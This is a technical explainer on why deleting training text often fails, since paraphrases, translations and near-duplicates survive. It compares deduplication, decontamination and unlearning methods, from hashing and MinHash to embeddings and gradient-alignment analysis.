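# How removed training data survives in paraphrases and near-duplicates

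## What it means to remove a training signal

Removing data from a language model means taking text out of its training data, or undoing the effect of text it has already learned from, so that the model lacks something it would otherwise have. Developers do this to stop a model from reciting private or copyrighted passages, to keep test questions out of the training data, to honour deletion requests, and to withhold dangerous knowledge. Most removal software looks for matching strings, so it misses many of the summaries, translations and lightly edited copies that repeat the same content across the web. How well a removal works depends on how much the model learns from the versions that remain.

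### How a model learns from text

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or part of a word, given all the text before it. In training, the model predicts each token of a passage in turn, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual token. This teaches the model facts as well as grammar. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that ends by naming the writer of *A Room of One's Own*. To predict "Virginia Woolf" there, a model has to learn that she wrote the book.

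The loss measures how badly the predictions went. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and the loss of a document x with N predicted tokens is the average:

L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ)

If the next word is "Trieste" and the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred, the loss at that point is about 4.6. If the model gave it a probability of one in two, the loss is about 0.7.

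A model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how much the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. For each batch of text, training adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A document's training signal is its contribution to these adjustments. Deleting the document removes its contribution, but other documents may still push the parameters in the same direction.

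Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data of Meta's Llama 4 models at up to 40 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller, chosen set, such as instructions paired with good responses.

Embeddings make it possible to compare texts by meaning rather than by their letters. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network produces to represent a text. Networks built for this purpose give texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million web documents and used this measure to find the nearest neighbours among them. Gradients are vectors too, and the cosine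 similarity between the gradients of two documents is their gradient alignment. When it is close to 1, training on either document pushes the model in nearly the same direction.

### Four reasons to remove data

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text and usually keeps one. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) recounts that developers adopted it to make models more useful and to protect private and confidential text, because models are far more likely to memorize a passage that recurs many times. Developers hope the model will be unable to recite the passage, but they don't expect it to be ignorant of the content, since one copy remains in the training data.

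Decontamination removes benchmark questions and answers from training data so that a model's test score reflects ability and not recall. The removal should not reduce that ability.

Unlearning tries to make an existing model behave as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set. Much of the early motivation was legal. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, and machine-learning researchers often read that right as covering trained models as well as datasets. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by computer scientists and lawyers, stresses that this reading is still disputed.

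Hazardous-knowledge filtering removes text on dangerous subjects, such as making biological weapons, usually before pretraining. The developer wants the model to lack a capability, so the filter has failed if the model can still guide a user through the procedure, even if it cannot quote a line of the removed papers.

### One fact in five versions

Suppose that a developer has to remove this sentence about an invented glassblower:

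> The glassblower Odile Marchetti opened her first workshop in Trieste in the spring of 1931.

Researchers like to use invented people for this work because a model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. The training data might contain five versions of the Marchetti sentence.

| Version | Text | Does a search for the exact sentence remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The glassblower Odile Marchetti opened her first workshop in Trieste in the spring of 1931. | Yes |
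| Three words changed | The glassmaker Odile Marchetti founded her first studio in Trieste in the spring of 1931. | No |
| Paraphrase | Trieste was where Odile Marchetti, who worked in glass, first set up shop on her own, a few months into 1931. | No |
| Translation | La soffiatrice di vetro Odile Marchetti aprì il suo primo laboratorio a Trieste nella primavera del 1931. | No |
| Two sentences that imply it | Odile Marchetti's first workshop opened next door to the Café Lenz, in the same week. / The Café Lenz opened in Trieste in April 1931. | No |

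The copy in the top row is an exact duplicate, a text or passage that appears again word for word. The version with three changed words is a fuzzy duplicate, a copy with some words or tokens replaced, inserted, dropped or reordered. It still shares seven consecutive words with the original ("in Trieste in the spring of 1931"), so a search for shorter matching runs would find it.

The paraphrase and the translation are semantic duplicates of the original. Kazdan and colleagues model a document as the product of a meaning and a surface form (its language, phrasing, and even capitalization), and count two documents as semantic duplicates when they share the meaning but differ in form. The longest run of words that the paraphrase shares with the original is Marchetti's name, so a string search loose enough to catch the paraphrase would also delete every other document that names her. The line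 between fuzzy and semantic duplicates is not sharp, because changing enough words in a fuzzy copy while keeping its meaning turns it into a paraphrase.

The last row is harder to classify. Neither sentence duplicates the original, and the two could appear in separate documents, one about Marchetti and one about cafés. Bogen and colleagues use the term "latent information" for what can be inferred from such pairs. In their example, we learn from one sentence that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and from another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. We can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no document states it.

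It is less certain whether a model will draw the inference. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris without written reasoning or examples in the prompt. But in a test reported in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to give a birth year that they could reach only through an intermediate person, again without writing out any steps. Models that answered the direct version of the question almost perfectly mostly guessed at this one. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, the largest in the test, reached about 50% accuracy, and even their advantage mostly vanished once the prompt held 500 tokens of background text.

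The two results are compatible. The Paris model was trained on a whole corpus of clues to one hidden fact, while the Café Lenz example has a single pair. The failure also concerns inference without written reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning can recall the café in one step and its city in the next, so a developer should not count on the pair being harmless.

A fourth term, which overlaps with those in the table, is representational near-duplicate: a text that a particular model represents almost identically to another, as measured by embeddings or gradients. For the gradient version, Kazdan and colleagues call two documents "effective duplicates" for a model if their gradient alignment is at least 1 − ε, for some small chosen ε. Two texts can therefore be effective duplicates for one model but not for another. The Italian sentence about Marchetti may provide nearly the same lesson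 again to a model fluent in Italian, but it is mostly foreign tokens to a model with hardly any Italian. The definition also doesn't require the two texts to mean the same thing, which will matter for data that pass on a trait without mentioning it.

### Wording, fact and skill

A model may keep the wording of the Marchetti sentence, the fact the sentence states, or something more general learned from similar texts, and each needs a different test.

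To test whether a model has learned a passage's wording, the tester gives it the beginning and checks whether it produces the rest. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) does this with documents about made-up events. The model must reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly, which the paper calls verbatim memorization. For example, a model has learned the wording of a sentence that begins "The glassblower Odile Marchetti opened her" if it can complete the sentence word for word.

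To test for the fact, the tester asks a question that the passage answers but does not contain, such as which city Marchetti first had a workshop in. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this factual memorization. So that guessing would not be enough, they put each question to a strong model with and without the source document, and their multiple-choice tests kept only the questions that no one could answer without it. Their experiments suggest that word-for-word recall and usable knowledge may arise under different conditions. Training on bare lists of the facts improved question-answering least, and training on varied documents about the same events improved it more.

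A skill or a disposition is harder to trace to any one sentence. A thousand pages of Marchetti's workshop notes might teach a model to diagnose cracks in cooling glass or to write in her clipped manner, and the model could still do either after every name, date and sentence from the notes was gone. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", discusses derived capabilities. Its main case is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The important test is whether the model has become better at problems it has never seen, and whether that improvement disappears when the solutions are removed. Asking it the original problems again shows little.

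Which of the three matters depends on who wants the data removed. A publisher's complaint is mostly about wording, because copyright protects expression and not the facts or ideas in a work. But Bogen and colleagues point out that courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar", which covers much more than exact strings. Someone who wants a model to forget a home address cares about the fact, not the sentence it came in. People worried about biological weapons care about the skill.

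Even the boundaries of the fact are unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A model that has forgotten Marchetti's workshop might still know that she lived in Trieste in the 1930s and paid rent on a furnace there, and no algorithm determines whether that is too much to retain.

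### The retrained model as a standard

The accepted way to show that a removal worked is to compare the model with one trained from scratch without the removed data. Asking the model and getting no answer is weak evidence, because a model can refuse to discuss Marchetti while everything it learned about her is still in its parameters.

Yoon and colleagues define unlearning by comparison with retraining on the training data D without the forget set F. Because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, retraining gives a distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning produces models with the same probability distribution as the retrained ones. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ up to a stated tolerance, and researchers may measure the difference in the models' parameters or in their behaviour. Under this definition, the unlearned model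 should lack any ability that the retrained model lacks, however useful, and keep any ability that the retrained model still has.

If F contains only the original sentence about Marchetti and the Italian translation stays in the data, the retrained model may well place her workshop in Trieste in 1931. By the definition, nothing has gone wrong. Yoon and colleagues accept this because the model is using data it was allowed to use. In their view, preventing the model from answering questions on the subject at all is a different goal from unlearning. Bogen and colleagues are less comfortable with the standard and put "gold standard" in quotation marks, because retraining removes only information that someone has found in the data and marked for deletion, not what the model infers from the rest.

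Both are right about their own question, but neither addresses the practical difficulty of choosing F. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) observe in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that a person who asks a model to stop reproducing a song or a book does not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates, among trillions of tokens, support the behaviour. A retrained model shows the effect of deleting a given list, but does not help anyone decide what belongs on it.

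Retraining from scratch is also seldom practical. It discards all the computation used to train the original model, and a company with many deletion requests would have to retrain repeatedly, even if it handled them in batches. Sometimes the original pipeline or the records of where the data came from no longer exist. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did train models, delete passages that the models could recite, and retrain from scratch. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and their dataset had 33.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the Llama 4 figure.

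At larger scales, researchers use substitutes for full retraining. Yoon and colleagues list a smaller retraining study, a saved copy of the model from before the disputed data was added, and a repeat of fine-tuning alone if the data entered at that stage. Several benchmarks use the last option. According to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), TOFU fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors and compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forget set. *FAME* (2025) does much the same with fictional actors in several languages, and trains its "Gold" reference model only on the retained data.

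Using invented authors makes the comparison clean but removes much of the difficulty, because the researchers wrote every document that mentions these people and know where each one is. Paraphrases of a real forget set are scattered through the pretraining data, and nobody has catalogued them. A benchmark with invented authors tests for such paraphrases only if its makers deliberately include some.

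## How software decides that two texts match

A matching program takes two texts, scores how alike they are, and treats them as the same if the score passes a similarity threshold. The strictest methods accept only identical strings, and the loosest ask a language model whether two passages mean the same thing. The sentence about the invented glassblower is short enough to test most of them by hand. Here are the original and its paraphrase again:

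> The glassblower Odile Marchetti opened her first workshop in Trieste in the spring of 1931.

> Trieste was where Odile Marchetti, who worked in glass, first set up shop on her own, a few months into 1931.

The fuzzy copy, which replaces three of the original words with "glassmaker", "founded" and "studio", is a useful comparison because several methods miss it too.

### Hashes and suffix arrays

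A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same number, while changing a single comma gives an unrelated one, so a program can find exact duplicates by sorting the numbers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) computed a 128-bit hash for every document in a filtered web crawl and kept one document per hash value, reducing the crawl from 38.7 billion documents to 12.7 billion. The method has no threshold to set, but it finds only exact duplicates. The three versions of the Marchetti sentence get unrelated numbers, as do two copies of a news article with different dates at the top.

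Some developers hash smaller units, such as single lines or paragraphs. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier web datasets whose developers did this. The method finds a paragraph pasted into a new page, but only if the copy is exact and the paragraph breaks are in the same places.

A suffix array finds shared passages wherever they begin and end. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined a whole dataset into one sequence and sorted all its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end. In their example, "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The repeated string "ana" begins two suffixes, which sorting places next to each other. The same happens to any repeated passage in a corpus, so the program only has to read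 down the list once and note where neighbours share a long enough beginning. Lee and colleagues set the minimum at 50 tokens and cut the shared passage out of one of the two documents.

With a 50-token minimum, a copy that changes one token in every 50 goes undetected, although 98% of it is identical. Documents shorter than 50 tokens can never match, and Lee and colleagues found that 90% of the documents in one dataset of single news sentences were that short. The Marchetti sentence has only 15 words, so this search would miss even an exact copy of it if the surrounding text were different.

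### N-gram rules

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Liu and colleagues call a text a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any document in it. If n is the length of the whole text, this is exact matching. A smaller n makes the rule looser.

Developers mostly use such rules for decontamination, where they know exactly which test questions to look for. For GPT-3, OpenAI set n to 13. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it deleted each 13-gram that matched a benchmark, along with a 200-character window around it. For GPT-4, OpenAI measured matches in characters instead and used them only to rescore the model without the affected questions. The method in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) removes spaces and symbols, picks three random 50-character substrings from each test question, and counts the question as contaminated if any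 of them occurs in a training document. OpenAI acknowledged that a small difference between the two texts could cause the method to miss a match.

Later rules often measure how much of a question matches. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta measured the share of a question's tokens that are part of an 8-gram also found in the pretraining data, and set a separate cut-off for each benchmark. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes a 50-character substring starting at each word and calls a test item "clean" if under 20% of these substrings occur in the corpus and "dirty" if at least 80% do.

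The plain rule is still in use six years after GPT-3. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers searched all their training data for 8-grams from benchmark questions. The worst-affected dataset had matches in 0.026% of its documents, and most of the matches they removed were near-exact copies. But an 8-gram search can only find texts that share eight consecutive words or tokens with a question, so the low rate gives little information about reworded questions.

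The table shows the n-grams that the original shares with the fuzzy copy and with the paraphrase, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It also gives the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct n-grams found in both texts divided by the number found in either.

| n | Shared with the fuzzy copy | Jaccard | Shared with the paraphrase | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 7 | 7/27 = 0.26 |
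| 2 | 8 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 1 | 1/33 = 0.03 |
| 3 | 5 | 5/21 = 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3/19 = 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 13-gram rule and an 8-gram rule both miss the two versions, though the fuzzy copy shares seven consecutive words with the original, only one short of eight. If a tokenizer splits "Trieste" or "1931" into pieces, the same run is at least eight tokens long, so the outcome can depend on whether the developer counts words or tokens. The 50-character rule also misses both versions, because the longest string shared with the original, not counting spaces, is 26 characters for the fuzzy copy and 14 for the paraphrase.

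Lowering n catches more variants but also flags more unrelated text. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) combines 13-grams with 7-grams and has to exempt stock phrases from multiple-choice tests, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only". The pipeline in *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a translated training corpus, discards a document only if the matching n-gram occurs fewer than ten times in the whole corpus. Even a small n doesn't help with translation. The Italian version of the Marchetti sentence, for example, shares little with the English except names and the date. An 8-gram rule is also impractical for test items with fewer than eight words, as *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out.

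### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

To find near copies among billions of web pages, developers compare whole documents by Jaccard similarity, usually on 5-grams, and aim to catch pairs that score above about 0.75 or 0.8. The fuzzy copy of the Marchetti sentence scores only 0.16, although 12 of its 15 words are unchanged. Each changed word can break five 5-grams, and the three changes are close together. In a long document with one changed word in every 50, 45 of every 50 5-grams survive. The two versions together then have 55 distinct 5-grams for every 50 words, so the similarity is 45/55, or 0.82. It drops to 0.75 at about one changed word in 35. Jaccard similarity therefore works well for a page with a few edited names and dates, but badly for text rewritten line by line.

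Calculating the score for every pair of documents in a web crawl would take far too long. MinHash estimates the score from a short signature for each document, and locality-sensitive hashing uses the signatures to select the pairs worth considering. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the procedure. The chance that it detects a pair can be derived in four steps.

1. A hash function gives every n-gram a number that is effectively random. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest number.
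2. Take all the n-grams that occur in either of two documents. Any of them is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the one that does is in both documents, both keep the same number, and otherwise they keep different ones. The chance of agreement is therefore the share of n-grams that the documents have in common, which is their Jaccard similarity s.
3. The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into b bands of r numbers each. The chance that two documents agree on all r numbers in a given band is s^r.
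4. The chance that they disagree somewhere in that band is 1 − s^r, and the chance that they disagree somewhere in every band is (1 − s^r)^b. The program flags a pair that agrees completely in at least one band, so

P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 hashes. For two texts with a similarity of 0.75, the chance that a given band matches is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The chance that all 14 bands fail to match is 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the program flags 77% of such pairs. At a similarity of 0.5 it flags 5%, and at 0.3 about 0.1%. The Marchetti paraphrase shares no 5-gram with the original, so their similarity is 0 and the program will not flag the paraphrase. Comparing single words would raise the similarity to 0.26, but the program would still flag such a pair only about three times in 10,000.

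More hash functions do not solve this. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 of them in 450 bands of 20. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of preparing training data, found this needlessly expensive and got a similar curve from 93 bands of 15. The formula gives these detection rates for four published settings:

| Source | Bands × hashes | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
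| Penedo and colleagues | 14 × 8 | 5% | 77% | 92% |
| Ettinger and colleagues | 26 × 11 | 1% | 67% | 90% |
| *DataComp-LM* | 93 × 15 | 0.3% | 71% | 96% |
| Lee and colleagues | 450 × 20 | 0.04% | 76% | 99.5% |

The larger settings separate pairs above the threshold from pairs below it more sharply. A text and its reworded version fall below the threshold, so the larger settings make that pair even less likely to be flagged.

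Many pipelines check the flagged pairs again. Ettinger and colleagues compute the actual Jaccard similarity on 3-grams, while *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) requires an estimated similarity above 0.8, using runs of five characters instead of five words. Changing a word alters a smaller share of these shorter runs, so light edits lower the similarity score less. These checks can only remove false matches, not recover a paraphrase that the bands never flagged.

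### Edit distance and soft pattern matching

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The original and the fuzzy copy both have 15 words and differ in three places, so their distance is 3. The paraphrase has 21 words, so its distance from the original is undefined. Even one extra word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one position. These limits make Hamming distance mostly useful for comparing fixed-length fingerprints. SimHash, which Penedo and colleagues mention as the method used for one earlier dataset, produces fingerprints that differ in only a few bits when the documents are similar.

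Levenshtein distance handles unequal lengths. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Lee and colleagues convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

edit similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

They count two documents as duplicates if MinHash flags the pair and their edit similarity is above 0.8. With edits counted in words, the fuzzy copy scores 1 − 3/15, which is exactly 0.8, so it just misses the threshold. For the paraphrase, the best alignment keeps only "Odile", "Marchetti", "first" and "1931" and substitutes or inserts the other 17 words, giving a score of 1 − 17/21, or 0.19.

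A looser edit threshold helps only with texts that reach this stage. The pipeline in *MeditronFO* (2026), built for medical language models, accepts a match when the normalized difference between a training sample and a test question is at most 0.5. The pipeline's makers say this catches lightly paraphrased copies, but it aligns only samples that share an 8-gram with the question. The Marchetti paraphrase shares nothing longer than a name with the original, so the pipeline would never align them.

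Levenshtein distance also treats all substitutions alike, so replacing "workshop" with "studio" adds as much distance as replacing it with "turnip". *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search program that takes meaning into account. The program gives each word a vector and looks for passages whose words have vectors close to those of the query's words, in the same order.

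A ten-word query with 20 possible substitutes for each word has about ten trillion variants, too many to search for one by one. SoftMatcha 2 instead builds matches one word at a time. For the query "olympics gold medal", it lists words similar to "olympics", looks them up in a suffix array, and discards any that the corpus does not contain. It extends the remaining words with words similar to "gold", discards the pairs that never occur, and repeats this for "medal". Most combinations of substitutes never appear in real text, so the list stays manageable. Yoneda and colleagues report searching 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds.

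The score for a passage of the same length as the query depends on the cosine similarity cᵢ between each query word and its counterpart:

similarity = 1 − log_β( Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1) + 1 ), with β = 10,000

An identical word has cᵢ = 1 and adds nothing to the sum. The worst match counts most, but the others still matter. In the paper's example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, and the whole phrase scores 0.62. If each of the three substitutes in the fuzzy Marchetti copy had a similarity of 0.7 to the word it replaced, the sentence would score 0.59. The program also multiplies the score by a factor below 1 for every inserted or deleted word, and this factor is closer to 1 for words that carry little information, such as "the".

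The user asks for a number of matches, and the program lowers its similarity threshold until it has found enough or the threshold gets too low. This is convenient for searching, but somebody still has to decide which results count as copies. The paraphrase would score far below the fuzzy copy, because "Trieste" has moved to the front and most of the other words have no match in the same order.

### Embeddings and LLM judges

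Embedding methods compare whole texts by the vectors that a neural network gives them, so word order and exact vocabulary matter much less. The best-known procedure for deduplication is SemDeDup. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, developed it mainly for images and also applied it to C4, a large collection of web text, as follows:

1. Run each document through a small language model and save the vector at its last token.
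2. Sort the vectors into 11,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around shared centres.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat pairs with a similarity of at least 1 − ε as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, keep the document least similar to the cluster's centre and remove the rest.

Comparing every document with every other is impossible at web scale, so the software compares only documents within the same cluster. As a result, it misses paraphrases that fall in different clusters. Fewer, larger clusters reduce that risk but require more comparisons.

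Abbas and colleagues choose ε by hand to get a dataset of the size they want, trying values on a tenth of the clusters. Their threshold therefore reflects how much data they want to keep, not the point at which two texts start to mean the same thing. A small ε removed templated pages that differ only in a name or a place, and a larger one also removed different advertisements for Nike shoes. Neither group is quite what a deletion request covers. For example, a templated page with "Turin" in place of "Trieste" looks nearly identical but states a different fact.

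Thresholds for a match vary. *CuraWeb* (2026) gives 0.95 as a typical fixed cut-off, but instead adds up penalties from several similar neighbours, so that one borderline match is not enough to delete a page. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which applies SemDeDup to text about manufacturing, uses a distance of 0.15, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.85. These figures are hard to compare because each network spreads its vectors out differently, so a score of 0.85 may mean a close paraphrase in one network and only a shared topic in another.

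With cruder vectors that simply count words, the cosine similarity is 0.84 between the original Marchetti sentence and the fuzzy copy, and 0.40 between the original and the paraphrase. A good neural embedding should give the paraphrase a much higher score, since it has learned that opening a workshop and setting up shop are similar. If the network has learned Italian, it should score the translation highly too. But it may also give a high score to a sentence about Marchetti closing the workshop in 1934. And if the original sentence is part of a long page about Trieste, the page's vector will mostly reflect the rest of the page.

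For the final decision, a program can give both texts to a language model and ask whether one is a rewording of the other. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) uses embeddings to find the training items closest to each test question and then has a strong model judge each pair. *IronLLM* (2026) does much the same for its fine-tuning data, sending pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a language model and then to human inspectors.

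A capable judge should recognise the Marchetti paraphrase as a match and reject the sentence about 1934. It has no numerical threshold, so its instructions have to define what counts as a match, for instance whether a mathematics problem with new numbers is still the same problem. The judge checks only the pairs that the embedding search has picked out. Because it checks them one at a time, it will probably miss both of the Café Lenz sentences, which reveal the location of Marchetti's workshop only when read together.

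### Removing a document or a passage

Once a program has found a match, it can delete the whole document or only the matching passage. MinHash and SemDeDup compare whole documents and either keep or discard each one in full. This suits mirrored pages and templates, but it leaves shared passages inside documents that are otherwise different.

Suppose two 1,000-word articles share only a 200-word quotation. Each has 996 5-grams, of which 196 come from the quotation. Their Jaccard similarity is 196/1,796, or 0.11, and with 14 bands of 8 hashes the chance of flagging the pair is about three in ten million. Both articles stay in the training data, so the model is trained on the quotation twice, or a thousand times if a thousand unrelated articles quote it.

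Sequence-level removal looks for the passage itself. A suffix array would find the quotation, since the quotation is much longer than 50 tokens, and the program could cut it from one article and leave the rest. Liu and colleagues use a sliding window as long as the target text and delete the window's contents wherever they share an n-gram with the target. Such cuts can leave short fragments, and OpenAI's program for GPT-3 discarded any under 200 characters after removing a match. Ettinger and colleagues look for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, and delete a whole stretch of text if it begins and ends with repeated strings and such strings cover at least 80% of it.

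The two kinds of removal complement each other, and Ettinger and colleagues use both. They remove identical documents with hashes, then near copies with MinHash, then repeated passages with a suffix array. Neither kind finds a passage paraphrased inside a different article, because the words do not match and the documents as wholes are not similar.

Some near copies survive because no program compares them. To make the work manageable, Ettinger and colleagues split their corpus into 32 parts for MinHash and 56 for the suffix array, and processed each part separately. If they assigned documents at random, two near copies had only about a one-in-32 chance of being in the same part for MinHash. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each of their 96 web snapshots separately, because removing duplicates across all of them had barely improved their models. A page that appears in 20 snapshots can therefore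 be in the final dataset 20 times.

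## Why a reworded document teaches the same thing

A string search that deletes the Marchetti sentence leaves its paraphrase and its translation in the training data. How much they make up for the deletion depends on how closely their gradients align with the original's. Calculating the effect of a single training step gives a first estimate.

### One training step on a paraphrase

Call the original x, a variant x′, the model's parameters θ, and the gradient of the loss on a document g. A training step on the variant moves the parameters a short distance against its gradient, where η is the learning rate:

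θ_new = θ − η g(x′)

For a small step, the loss on the original changes by approximately

L(x; θ_new) − L(x; θ) ≈ −η g(x) · g(x′)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It equals the product of the gradients' lengths and their alignment. If the alignment is positive, a step on the variant also lowers the loss on the original, even if the model never trains on it. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) compared this first-order approximation with actual loss changes in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found an error generally below 10%.

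If all the gradients have the same length and the effect of one step on the original counts as one unit of learning, a paraphrase with an alignment of 0.3 adds 0.3 units. An original and five such paraphrases provide 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 units. Deleting the original leaves 1.5 units, or 60%. Weaker paraphrases can preserve as much of the learning if there are more of them. With twenty paraphrases at an alignment of 0.1, deleting the original would leave two of three units, or 67%.

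The 0.3 is an illustrative value. Real gradients differ in length, and a document with a longer gradient has more effect on the update. The example keeps lengths and alignments fixed, though both change during training. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas optimizers such as Adam rescale the update for each parameter, and it leaves out every other document about Trieste or glass.

The 60% is probably too low because it also assumes that the effects add up. In practice, the model learns less from each copy after it has learned from others. Wang and colleagues derive a more exact, second-order formula with a term for the interaction between documents in the same batch. When a batch contains many similar copies, this term lowers the contribution of each. As a rough illustration, suppose that every unit of learning halves what the model still has to learn. Then the model learns 82%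 of the material from 2.5 units and 65% from 1.5 units, so 79% of the learning survives the deletion.

### Alignment in real models

Kazdan and colleagues measured the gradient alignment between original documents and altered versions of them. They used 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and cut each to at most 2,000 tokens. Each document had six altered versions. For three of them, they replaced about 5% of the characters at random, dropped about 5% of the words, or capitalized every other character. The other three were Chinese, French and German translations from Google's translation service. The researchers computed alignment over all of a model's parameters and used random pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline.

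In the weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no more aligned with their originals than pairs of unrelated English documents were with each other, and some were less aligned. Language and capitalization affected these models' gradients more than content did. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently more aligned than the unrelated pairs.

The same change happens as a single model trains. Kazdan and colleagues tracked it with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered version of a document is more aligned with its original than a randomly chosen unrelated document is. The AUC was near 0.5 early in training, no better than chance, and rose as training continued. Larger models reached any given AUC in fewer steps.

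Kazdan and colleagues conclude that semantic duplicates increasingly act like exact duplicates. The trend is well supported, but a high AUC only requires translations to score reliably above unrelated pages, which they could do with an alignment far below the 1 of an exact duplicate. Variants can also make a deletion ineffective without coming close to 1. The five paraphrases in the example, at 0.3 each, are far from "effective duplicates", but together they outweigh the original.

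None of the six alterations is a paraphrase, but Wang and colleagues tested paraphrases in a small GPT-2 model. They had GPT-4 rewrite a training text more and more freely, then ranked about 320,000 training texts by how much each had helped lower the loss on each rewrite. The original text ranked first for the ordinary paraphrases and about 32nd on average for the heavy ones.

Shared vocabulary could explain much of this. BM25, a search method that scores texts by the words they have in common, also ranked the original near the top for the heavy paraphrases, at 1.6 on average. New texts on a similar topic give clearer evidence of an effect beyond shared words. The original ranked about 146th for these by contribution, but only about 20,900th by BM25. However, these texts share the original's topic but not its meaning. The original described a band's new line-up, and one of the new texts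 was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz.

### Meaning and wording in the gradient

To explain the trend, Kazdan and colleagues split the gradient of a document into three parts:

g(x) = μ + δ + ξ

The global part μ is the same for all documents. The semantic part δ is the same for all documents with the same meaning, whatever their language or phrasing. The surface part ξ belongs to the particular wording. The semantic gradient share q is the fraction of the gradient that comes from meaning, in terms of average squared length and leaving out the global part:

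q = E‖δ‖² / E‖g − μ‖²

If the surface parts of two semantic duplicates' gradients are unrelated to each other and to δ, q is also the duplicates' expected alignment. Subtracting μ from both gradients leaves the same δ in each, plus two different surface parts. The products involving the surface parts average out to zero, so the inner product is about ‖δ‖². The squared length of what remains of each gradient is about ‖δ‖² + ‖ξ‖², and dividing the inner product by this gives q. For two unrelated documents, the alignment is about zero.

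The assumption fits a translation into another script better than it fits a fuzzy duplicate. The Marchetti sentence with three changed words keeps most of the original's wording, so the surface parts of the two sentences also overlap, and the alignment should be higher than q.

In the earlier example, the 60% that remains after deleting the original consists entirely of learning about meaning. With q = 0.3, the original contributes 0.3 units of learning from its meaning and 0.7 from its wording, while each of the five paraphrases adds 0.3 units from meaning. Deleting the original removes all 0.7 units about the wording, which helps a good deal if a publisher wants the model to stop reciting the sentence. This holds only if the remaining documents are true paraphrases, because verbatim memory depends mostly on shared tokens. Deletion does very little to make the model forget the fact, because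 the paraphrases still provide 1.5 of the six documents' 1.8 units about meaning, or 83%.

Kazdan and colleagues were more interested in wasted training data than in deletion. If a model trains on n documents that draw on K_eff distinct meanings, their formula for the number of independent documents that this is worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + q (n − 1) / K_eff)

K_eff is the effective number of meanings, 1/Σw², where w is the share of documents with a given meaning. It equals the actual number of meanings if all are equally common, and is lower if a few dominate. Ten million documents spread evenly over one million meanings are equivalent to about 6.7 million independent documents for a weak model with q = 0.05, and about one million for a strong model with q = 0.9. Adding more versions of the same meanings cannot raise the equivalent number above K_eff/q.

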